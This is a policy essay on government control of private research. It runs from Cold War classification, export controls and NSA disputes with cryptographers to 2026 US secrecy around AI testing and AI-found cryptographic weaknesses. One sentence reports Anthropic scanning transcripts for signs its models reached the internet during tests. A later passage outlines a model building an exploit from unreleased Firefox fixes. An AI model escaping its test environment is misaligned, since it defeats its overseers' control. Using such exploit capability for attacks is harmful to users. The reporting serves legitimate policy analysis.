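Private companies and universities do most AI research, and officials can't classify their work at will. Obama's executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, so a company's discovery doesn't come under government control just because an agency finds it alarming. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

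Carter's 1978 order was more explicit about private research that drew on no classified information. Officials could not classify the results unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in them. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted this rule in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

The government therefore needs another legal basis to control private research. One is a secrecy order, which it can impose only on inventors who apply for a patent. The others are contracts, export controls and the Atomic Energy Act.

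### Contracts and export controls

An agency that pays for research can make secrecy a condition of funding. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, approved a grant to Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. The grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that MIT objected to the same wording for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated a different version.

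Researchers can avoid such terms by refusing the money. The NSA had offered to fund Adleman's project, but he didn't want its money because he feared the agency might classify his work. A company that pays for its own research has even less reason to accept such terms.

Export controls apply regardless of who funds the work. They cover technical information as well as goods, and sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the government had used these rules to restrict what academics presented at open scientific meetings. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the organizers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. Other foreign attendees had to promise not to pass on unpublished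 information to anyone from the Eastern bloc.

The rules mostly exempt information that is already public, so a researcher can often escape them by publishing. Shortly before the conference, the same department advised Congress against even monitoring publications for sensitive technology. It expected monitoring to be expensive and largely ineffective, since Americans had published an estimated 1.5 million scientific and technical reports in 1978.

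The government could close this gap by treating publication as an export, but that would probably violate the First Amendment. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding someone to publish, is unconstitutional. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel applied this principle to cryptography in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. It concluded that the government could not require private scientists to get an arms-export license before disclosing their ideas, but that a narrower review with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards might be lawful.

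In the 1990s a federal judge, Marilyn Patel, struck down export rules on encryption software as a prior restraint on speech. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the case set no binding precedent, but they expect courts to treat the classification of private AI research as a prior restraint too. The government would then have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

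Punishing people after they publish may be easier to defend than requiring a license beforehand. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* advised that rules imposing such punishment could cover far more than a licensing system could. The threat of prison might deter publication, but if someone published anyway, the punishment would come after the information was out.

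### Directive 189

In September 1985, after several years of disputes over government control of research, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189. It deals with fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control of federally funded research of this kind at a university or laboratory, the funding agency should classify it. Otherwise the government may not restrict how researchers carry out or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes".

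The directive was meant to let scientists discuss any research that was not classified. Its exception for statutes weakens this protection, because export controls are based on statutes. The directive could also encourage overclassification, since an official worried about a result has no milder restriction to use.

The directive offers little protection to companies because it excludes proprietary research. Its definition of fundamental research covers a university group that has a federal grant and publishes its methods, but not an AI company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets.

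### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception to these limits. Its Restricted Data category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information on these subjects is secret unless the government releases it. According to the Moynihan Commission, the Energy Department based 80 to 90 percent of its classification decisions on the act.

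The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have let officials restrict technical information but not the basic science related to it. Congress dropped that distinction after news of Soviet spying on atomic projects. The law's drafters still expected the secrets to be temporary. A Senate report called them "secrets of nature" that other countries could and would discover.

The Atomic Energy Act can apply even to people who have never seen a government secret. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that an AI model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might also be communicating Restricted Data. If a developer released a model for download and anyone could extract such information from it, the model itself might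 be born secret.

The act wouldn't cover a new training method or an attack on an encryption system, however dangerous, unless it revealed nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson also rely heavily on one court case, which ended before any appeals court could decide whether the act was constitutional when applied to private citizens.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, and the magazine refused. On March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction.

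Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" in developing a weapon that only five countries had built. He also reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly blocked publication, but no one could undo a nuclear war that publication helped cause.

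In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because two secret weapons reports, declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. The government admitted that one of them contained all three ideas it called the essential secret of the bomb. Warren could not tell whether foreign agents had seen the reports, and left the injunction in place.

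Meanwhile, other people were publishing the information that the magazine could not. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator about published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the bomb in a letter to another senator. After a newspaper published that letter, the government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

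According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban lasted six months and 19 days. The defendants spent about $250,000 on lawyers, and the government prosecuted no one.

The case shows that a court may enforce the act against a journalist, at least for a while. But the injunction named only the magazine, two of its editors and Morland, so it could not stop Hansen. The lawsuit also drew attention to the article. A foreign government might have ignored a freelance writer's article in a small magazine, but the attempt to suppress it suggested that he had got the physics right.

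The government had time to sue because it saw the article before the magazine printed it. A researcher who posts a paper online gives no such warning, and readers may copy it before a judge can act. A failure of secrecy also mattered less for the hydrogen bomb than it would in many fields, because a reader who understood the bomb still needed nuclear material and factories, which governments could try to control.

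### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had no similar law for cryptography, though it sometimes acted as if it did. In April 1977, two of its officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had already checked and found no directive that covered research. One of the NSA officials remarked that the agency "would have to get a law passed".

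The officials were reacting to the public-key method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had published the year before. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded their method as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing work on cryptography could break the arms-export rules. Meyer worked for the NSA, but he gave only his home address. A Senate committee later found that the letter was his own idea.

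Hellman and two of his students were due to speak at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman, but warned that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you". On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood beside him on the stage. No one was prosecuted, and the audience heard the same results it would have heard without the letter.

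The NSA then used secrecy orders. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. A group of inventors in Seattle received another for a cheap device that scrambled voices. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the Seattle group's in October.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the first order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the second himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that the NSA should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. He also said that Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. The law thus gave inventors a reason to publish quickly, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

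Inman sought a law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, but the agency's internal history called his bill "dead on arrival". The agency could still ask researchers to hold back, and it reportedly did so again with two AI companies in late 2026.

### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member group, including Davida and the NSA's top lawyer, to find a compromise. The group did not seek security clearances, so its academic members had to take it on faith that publication could do harm. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge whether it was needed.

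Under the system they proposed in 1981, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would suggest changes, deletions or a delay, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Even after an appeal, neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida voted against the plan, fearing that it would lead to compulsory controls.

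According to Wallerstein, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and had found a security problem in two. The agency and the authors settled both cases. Landau puts the early total at 35 papers in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, also with two that needed changes. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500. The NSA no longer gave exact figures, but it said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld a paper from publication at the NSA's request.

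Only 4 to 6 percent of early submissions raised a problem, but this doesn't show how often cryptography papers were dangerous, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit. The figures also exclude researchers who avoided sensitive topics. The NSA worried most about a single "blockbuster" paper that might bypass the review, which a voluntary system could not prevent. Landau found that some computer scientists thought even voluntary review discouraged research, although relations with the agency had become fairly comfortable.

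The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It had depended on the field being very small. In 1982, a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had enough experts to understand the papers and knew exactly which secrets it wanted to protect. Wallerstein warned that other fields lacked these advantages.

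Expert reviewers could also miss important work. The NSA had approved an NSF grant application from Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat. It was also hard to tell which papers were purely theoretical. Davida told a House subcommittee that theory and application often differed little in computer science, because microprocessors let people turn an abstract idea into a working machine overnight.

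The NSA had more influence over products than over papers. In the 1970s IBM designed the encryption method that became the government's standard and that banks widely used. IBM wanted 64-bit keys, the NSA pressed for 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key had 1/256 as many to test as with 64 bits. The shorter key gave the NSA a weaker standard without stopping anyone from publishing, but it also left American users less protected.

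### Whether the controls bought useful time

In the *Progressive* case, Warren argued that delay alone could be valuable, noting that Hitler's rockets had come too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. The NSA had a similar reason to want publication delayed, because governments use encryption machines for decades. Some American equipment in service in 1982 dated from soon after the war, and early publication of new theory could have shortened its working life.

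The best example of useful delay predates government control of atomic research. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues voluntarily withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. Mark and Scher cite a history of classification that suggests the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

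This is one case, and Germany's effort had other weaknesses. Stopping publication could also reveal that secret research was under way. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the United States had made the work secret and urged Stalin to start building a bomb, according to a historian quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations.

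A similar gain is harder to find in cryptography. The NSA delayed few papers, and the most important ideas were public before voluntary review began. Inman later said that the academics' methods had spread more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. But he attributed the slow spread to a lack of demand outside governments, not to the agency's controls.

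Hellman argued at the time that there was little to protect, citing an outside estimate that the NSA could read only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. The estimate was a guess, and a small share could still include very valuable messages. But Inman later put more weight on defense. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly the academics' methods could protect American companies as well as the government.

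## Secrecy around AI research in 2026 and proposals to extend it

Most of what the American government made secret about AI in 2026 was its own work on private companies' models: how it tests them, what it finds, and who may use them early. The government can classify this information because it owns it, but it has much less power over what the companies discover themselves. Even so, by autumn the NSA had asked several companies to stop some of their research, according to news reports.

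The leading American developers already keep trade secrets. They generally don't publish their training methods or the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company can sell these secrets, share them with a partner or publish them without government permission, and its staff need no security clearance to see them.

### A classified test for new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and agencies share the results with developers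 only "as appropriate".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. A separate part of the order called for a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate the search for software flaws. The clearinghouse was due by July 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

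Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the company gives it to other trusted partners. Semafor instead described this as 30 days before the model's release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on March 31 and to the public on May 1, the government could have it from March 1, two months before the public.

The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, responded that only part of the process is voluntary. He complained that the NSA applies the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", whether or not the company joins the program (Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the order's text, the label alone does not require a company to do anything, so its importance depends on how officials use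 it.

VandeHei (2026) reported in Axios (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei did not name the models or the sources. If the account is right, the review works much like the preclearance that the order disclaims.

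The week after Trump signed the order, the government also banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

One good reason for secrecy is that developers could train their models on published test questions. Another is that a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. These reasons apply less strongly to the threshold and to the procedure for disputing a result, and an evaluator can publish the threshold without publishing the questions. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticized the order for classifying the standard for judging models.

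### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on August 1 and had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not plan to publish the details. People who spoke to Politico said the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organizations from both sides of politics had asked for the text.

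By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. According to the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it asked in August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement, and sued on September 1. It argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress. Its complaint called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

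The government responded quickly, handing over 132 pages in mid-September with nearly all the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed almost nothing except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld another 30 records in full, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public learned more from the index that came with the refusal than from the earlier blacked-out pages. The table draws on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

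| Withheld records | Number | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 1 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 1 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 28 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

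The government identified only one record on the framework's legal authority, the draft order, which predates the signed order by nine days. Outsiders therefore can't check what power the government thinks it is using.

In its letter, the government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording does not match the definition of any of the three classification levels. The mismatch may be careless drafting, but it makes it unclear which level officials think applies to the information.

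The case for withholding the list of trusted partners is fairly strong, because it would show attackers where to find models with unusual hacking abilities. The case for withholding the framework is harder to assess. A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy by arguing that there was not yet much to hide, since no one knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist saw the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on models useful for attacking or defending computers, which it would want to keep private anyway. This argument supports hiding test results more than it supports hiding the rules under which companies submit to testing.

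Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy makes corruption and avoidable mistakes more likely when only a few powerful people know the rules. No court ruling on the refusal had appeared by early November.

### Test results the public no longer sees

Until mid-2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, published some of the government's evaluations of AI models. In June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public learns.

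The pause outlasted the order's deadlines. In November the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same story, added that officials at the center had been told to report informally to a White House office. The center had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

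Members of both parties objected. In a letter of June 26, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials about the reports (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wanted the center to publish its research where possible, because companies that build models and tests could learn from it. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked the Commerce Department in August why officials had blocked the assessments and removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Khanna also criticized the center for refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. Those findings concern foreign products, so withholding them does little to protect American companies' secrets.

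An instruction to stop publishing is simpler than classification because no official has to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, choose a classification level or set an end date. The unpublished reports also don't appear in any count of classified documents. The public can still request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but Protect Democracy's experience suggests that such requests may produce little.

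### The cryptography dispute

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

Anthropic (2026) published a fuller account on December 5 in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

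The companies did not name the affected methods, but they urged everyone to move faster to the new standards, which rest on different mathematics. This suggests that the problem lies in older public-key methods, the family that includes RSA. The companies also did not say whether both teams had found the same weaknesses. If both had, others with similar models could probably find them too.

VandeHei reported that the discoveries alarmed the NSA and that the administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA also wanted to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

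Accounts differ on what the companies did next. A Reuters story of December 6, published in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that all three had paused work at the NSA's request. Both said that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. On November 30, The Information had reported that OpenAI had paused. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had complied.

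Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause, and these measures neither confirm nor rule one out. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred its reporters to the statement.

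On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The government kept the discoveries secret. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

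The rules now under discussion would go further than a pause. Reuters's sources said that the NSA was considering three measures:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

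The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private-company employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

### The arguments over cryptography

The best argument for secrecy is that the internet can't change its encryption quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch to the new standards by years, and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Other organizations may take much longer. If a rival learned the attack first, it could use it against everyone who had not yet switched. It could also read messages it had already intercepted and stored, which no later upgrade can protect.

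In a podcast on December 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. The day before, however, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whom the two companies cited, gave that warning. Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it, so stopping those attempts also makes it harder to know which systems are safe.

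Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts also thought research controls would harm national security.

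One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had so far lost nearly two months of work, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, and Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problem, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. But the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, and a company could be further ahead or behind in cryptography. The comparison also leaves out what the NSA's own cryptographers may have learned in the meantime, which the public can't know.

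Clearances would create a particular problem for foreign researchers. American AI companies employ experts from around the world and would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for American staff. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own discoveries once the government classified them.

### Wider proposals

The NSA's demand for a first look is the narrowest of the secrecy proposals, since it mainly concerns individual findings. A secret finding can expire, because an attack on an encryption method loses most of its value once people stop using the method and the old messages no longer matter. Other proposals would keep broader kinds of information secret, often for longer.

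Some proposals would extend secrecy to research methods. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies did far too little to protect their training methods. A rival who stole a better method could get more from the same computers, so he wanted companies to guard these "algorithmic secrets" years before the models themselves became dangerous. A 2025 legal paper by Mark and Scher, motivated by the dangers of AI rather than competition with China, examined how Congress might license AI development and restrict research, and which constitutional challenges such laws would face.

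Methods are hard to keep secret because researchers often move between companies and may be able to explain a useful change to a training method in a short conversation. Dangerous methods are also hard to identify in advance, since the same improvement can make both a medical model and a hacking model cheaper to train.

Model weights are easier to define and guard. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its computers and watching for unusually large transfers. A thief who gets a complete copy can run the model without paying to train it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed treating the most capable AI somewhat like material for weapons of mass destruction.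 Governments would track advanced chips and help keep weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Protecting weights in this way does not require classifying them. A company can keep a model's weights secret while selling access to the model and publishing research about it. The main scientific loss is to outside researchers, who usually need the weights to study a model's inner workings.

The broadest proposals would put AI research under government direction. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. It did so mainly because of competition with China. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of such a project by the late 2020s, with the core researchers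 working in secure facilities. Soghoian described even the NSA's narrower rules as "nationalising" encryption research. Under the reported proposals, however, the companies would still employ the researchers and own the models.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, even though they wanted to protect model weights. They argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build an AI that could give it lasting military dominance. China might race to build its own, or sabotage the American project before it succeeded. Secrecy could increase that danger, because a rival that can't see a project's progress may assume the worst and act early.

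## What the measured costs imply for classifying AI research

Secrecy will probably harm AI research as it harmed earlier research only where the same conditions exist. Those conditions are a better guide than the old percentages. Secrecy reduced citations to older patents by about 40 percent because outsiders couldn't build on work they couldn't read. Outsiders may well face the same problem in AI, but the 40 percent figure doesn't predict the size of the loss at an AI company.

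| Past cost | What produced it | Does AI research meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread by copying | Many people repeated one secret in new documents | Yes, and AI agents produce documents faster than people do |
| Wrong markings | Officials risked punishment mainly for releasing too much, and relied on vague guides | Probably, because most AI methods have both harmless and dangerous uses |
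| Money | Clearances, guarded buildings and separate networks | Yes, and many companies would be paying for them for the first time |
| Lost follow-on work | Outsiders would have used the invention if they had seen it | Fully at universities, partly at companies that already keep methods secret |
| Worse decisions | No one could tell in advance who needed the information | Yes, especially for safety problems that several companies share |
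| Weaker oversight | The agency with the secrets helped decide who could check it | Yes, as the lawsuit over the White House framework shows |

Copying could be a much larger problem at an AI company than in a government office. In 2026 Anthropic searched records of its models' work for signs that the models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If each had contained one classified fact, the company would have had to mark them all, a number equal to a sixth of the derivative classification decisions the whole government reported for 2016.

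The measured error rates don't apply to AI research, because the audits behind them covered old records and defense policy papers. But officials classifying AI research would probably have the same incentive to overclassify. An official who releases a dangerous training method could be blamed for an attack, while no one is likely to trace a medical model's delay to an unnecessary classification marking.

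Security costs would behave differently at first. The government saves little by declassifying a few secrets because it has already paid for most of the guards, clearances and networks. At a company without these, the first classified project would bring most of the fixed cost, and later projects would add much less. The company would then have little financial reason to keep its list of secrets short.

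Losing staff could cost more than the buildings. Over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, according to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's AI policies, considers this a security risk. With so many foreign researchers, a clearance rule could also interrupt much of the companies' work.

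In June 2026, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, including the company's own foreign employees as well as its customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense research institute RUSI, says Anthropic suspended access for everyone because complying selectively was too difficult. The government lifted the ban on the public model after 18 days. The ban was an export control, but it gave a small preview of classification, because a clearance requirement would also divide research teams largely by nationality.

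### How soon rivals catch up

The value of a secret depends on how long rivals need to discover it themselves. No one has measured this for individual AI discoveries. The best available substitute is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed models.

For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first had an equal score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, 175 for the American model Amazon Ergo and 64 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

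Rivals seem to need longer to match hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on individual hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that a model whose weights were released in November could match a closed model from June.

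The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3, that model's predecessor, was far behind American models at turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These comparisons count from a closed model's public release, but its developer has had the model for longer. The America First Policy Institute estimates that companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Adding two months to AISI's July range gives a gap of six to nine months between a company's first use of a hacking ability and the ability's appearance in an open model.

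A rival can also match a score by another method without ever repeating the original discovery. These lags come from a period when American companies sold access to their models and published some research, so stricter secrecy might lengthen them.

Even well-informed people can misjudge a lead. In April 2026, CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model with comparable hacking abilities. That same month, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An official who had used the six-month estimate to decide how long a marking should last would have been badly wrong.

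### How long a marking should last

Suppose keeping a result secret brings a benefit worth B each month until a rival finds the same result, and imposes a cost of C each month while the result stays classified. If the rival needs six months and the result stays classified for ten years, the total benefit is 6B and the total cost is 120C, so secrecy is worthwhile only if B is more than 20 times C.

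The monthly cost may fall after six months if the rival publishes the result, because American researchers can then read the rival's version, though they may still be unable to use their own data or discuss the work freely. If the cost falls to a quarter of C, the ten-year marking costs 6C for the first six months and 28.5C for the remaining 114 months, or 34.5C in total, so B has to exceed only 5.75C.

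| Length of marking | B must exceed, if the cost stays at C | B must exceed, if the cost falls to a quarter of C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20C | 5.75C |
| 1 year | 2C | 1.25C |
| 6 months | 1C | 1C |

Shortening the classification from ten years to one lowers the required benefit by nine-tenths if the yearly cost stays constant. If the rival also keeps its result secret, the yearly cost may not fall over time, and the middle column applies.

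Faster rediscovery makes long markings harder to justify. If the rival needs only two months and the cost is constant, B must exceed 60C for a ten-year marking and 6C for a one-year marking.

A marking can also expire too soon. If the rival needs 18 months, a one-year marking loses six months of benefit. Officials could avoid most of that loss by renewing the marking when they have evidence that no rival has caught up. A short term, renewable only with such evidence, therefore works better under uncertainty than a long term that no one reviews.

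The calculation so far assumes that the benefit of secrecy disappears when one rival succeeds. Some benefit may remain, however, if secrecy still keeps the result from criminals or less capable governments. Suppose the benefit falls to a tenth of B instead of zero, while the cost stays at C. The total benefit of the ten-year marking is then 17.4B, and B must exceed about 6.9C for the benefit to outweigh the cost. The length of the marking should therefore depend partly on who could still do harm with the result after the strongest rival has it.

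### Attacks, weights, methods and safety results

Secrecy is easiest to justify for a discovery that is dangerous in itself, such as a working attack on a widely used cipher. The benefit of keeping it secret is large, the secret is easy to define, and it eventually loses its value.

A short delay in publication can be valuable for ordinary software flaws too. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the AI model GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built an attack that could read files on a website visitor's computer. Keeping the fixes secret would have helped users until they had the update, but would have protected almost no one in the years afterward.

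Companies can create such a delay without classifying anything. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). Anthropic published that account, so it was assessing its own policy, and finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it. Still, the count is some of the best public evidence that a few months' head start can be useful.

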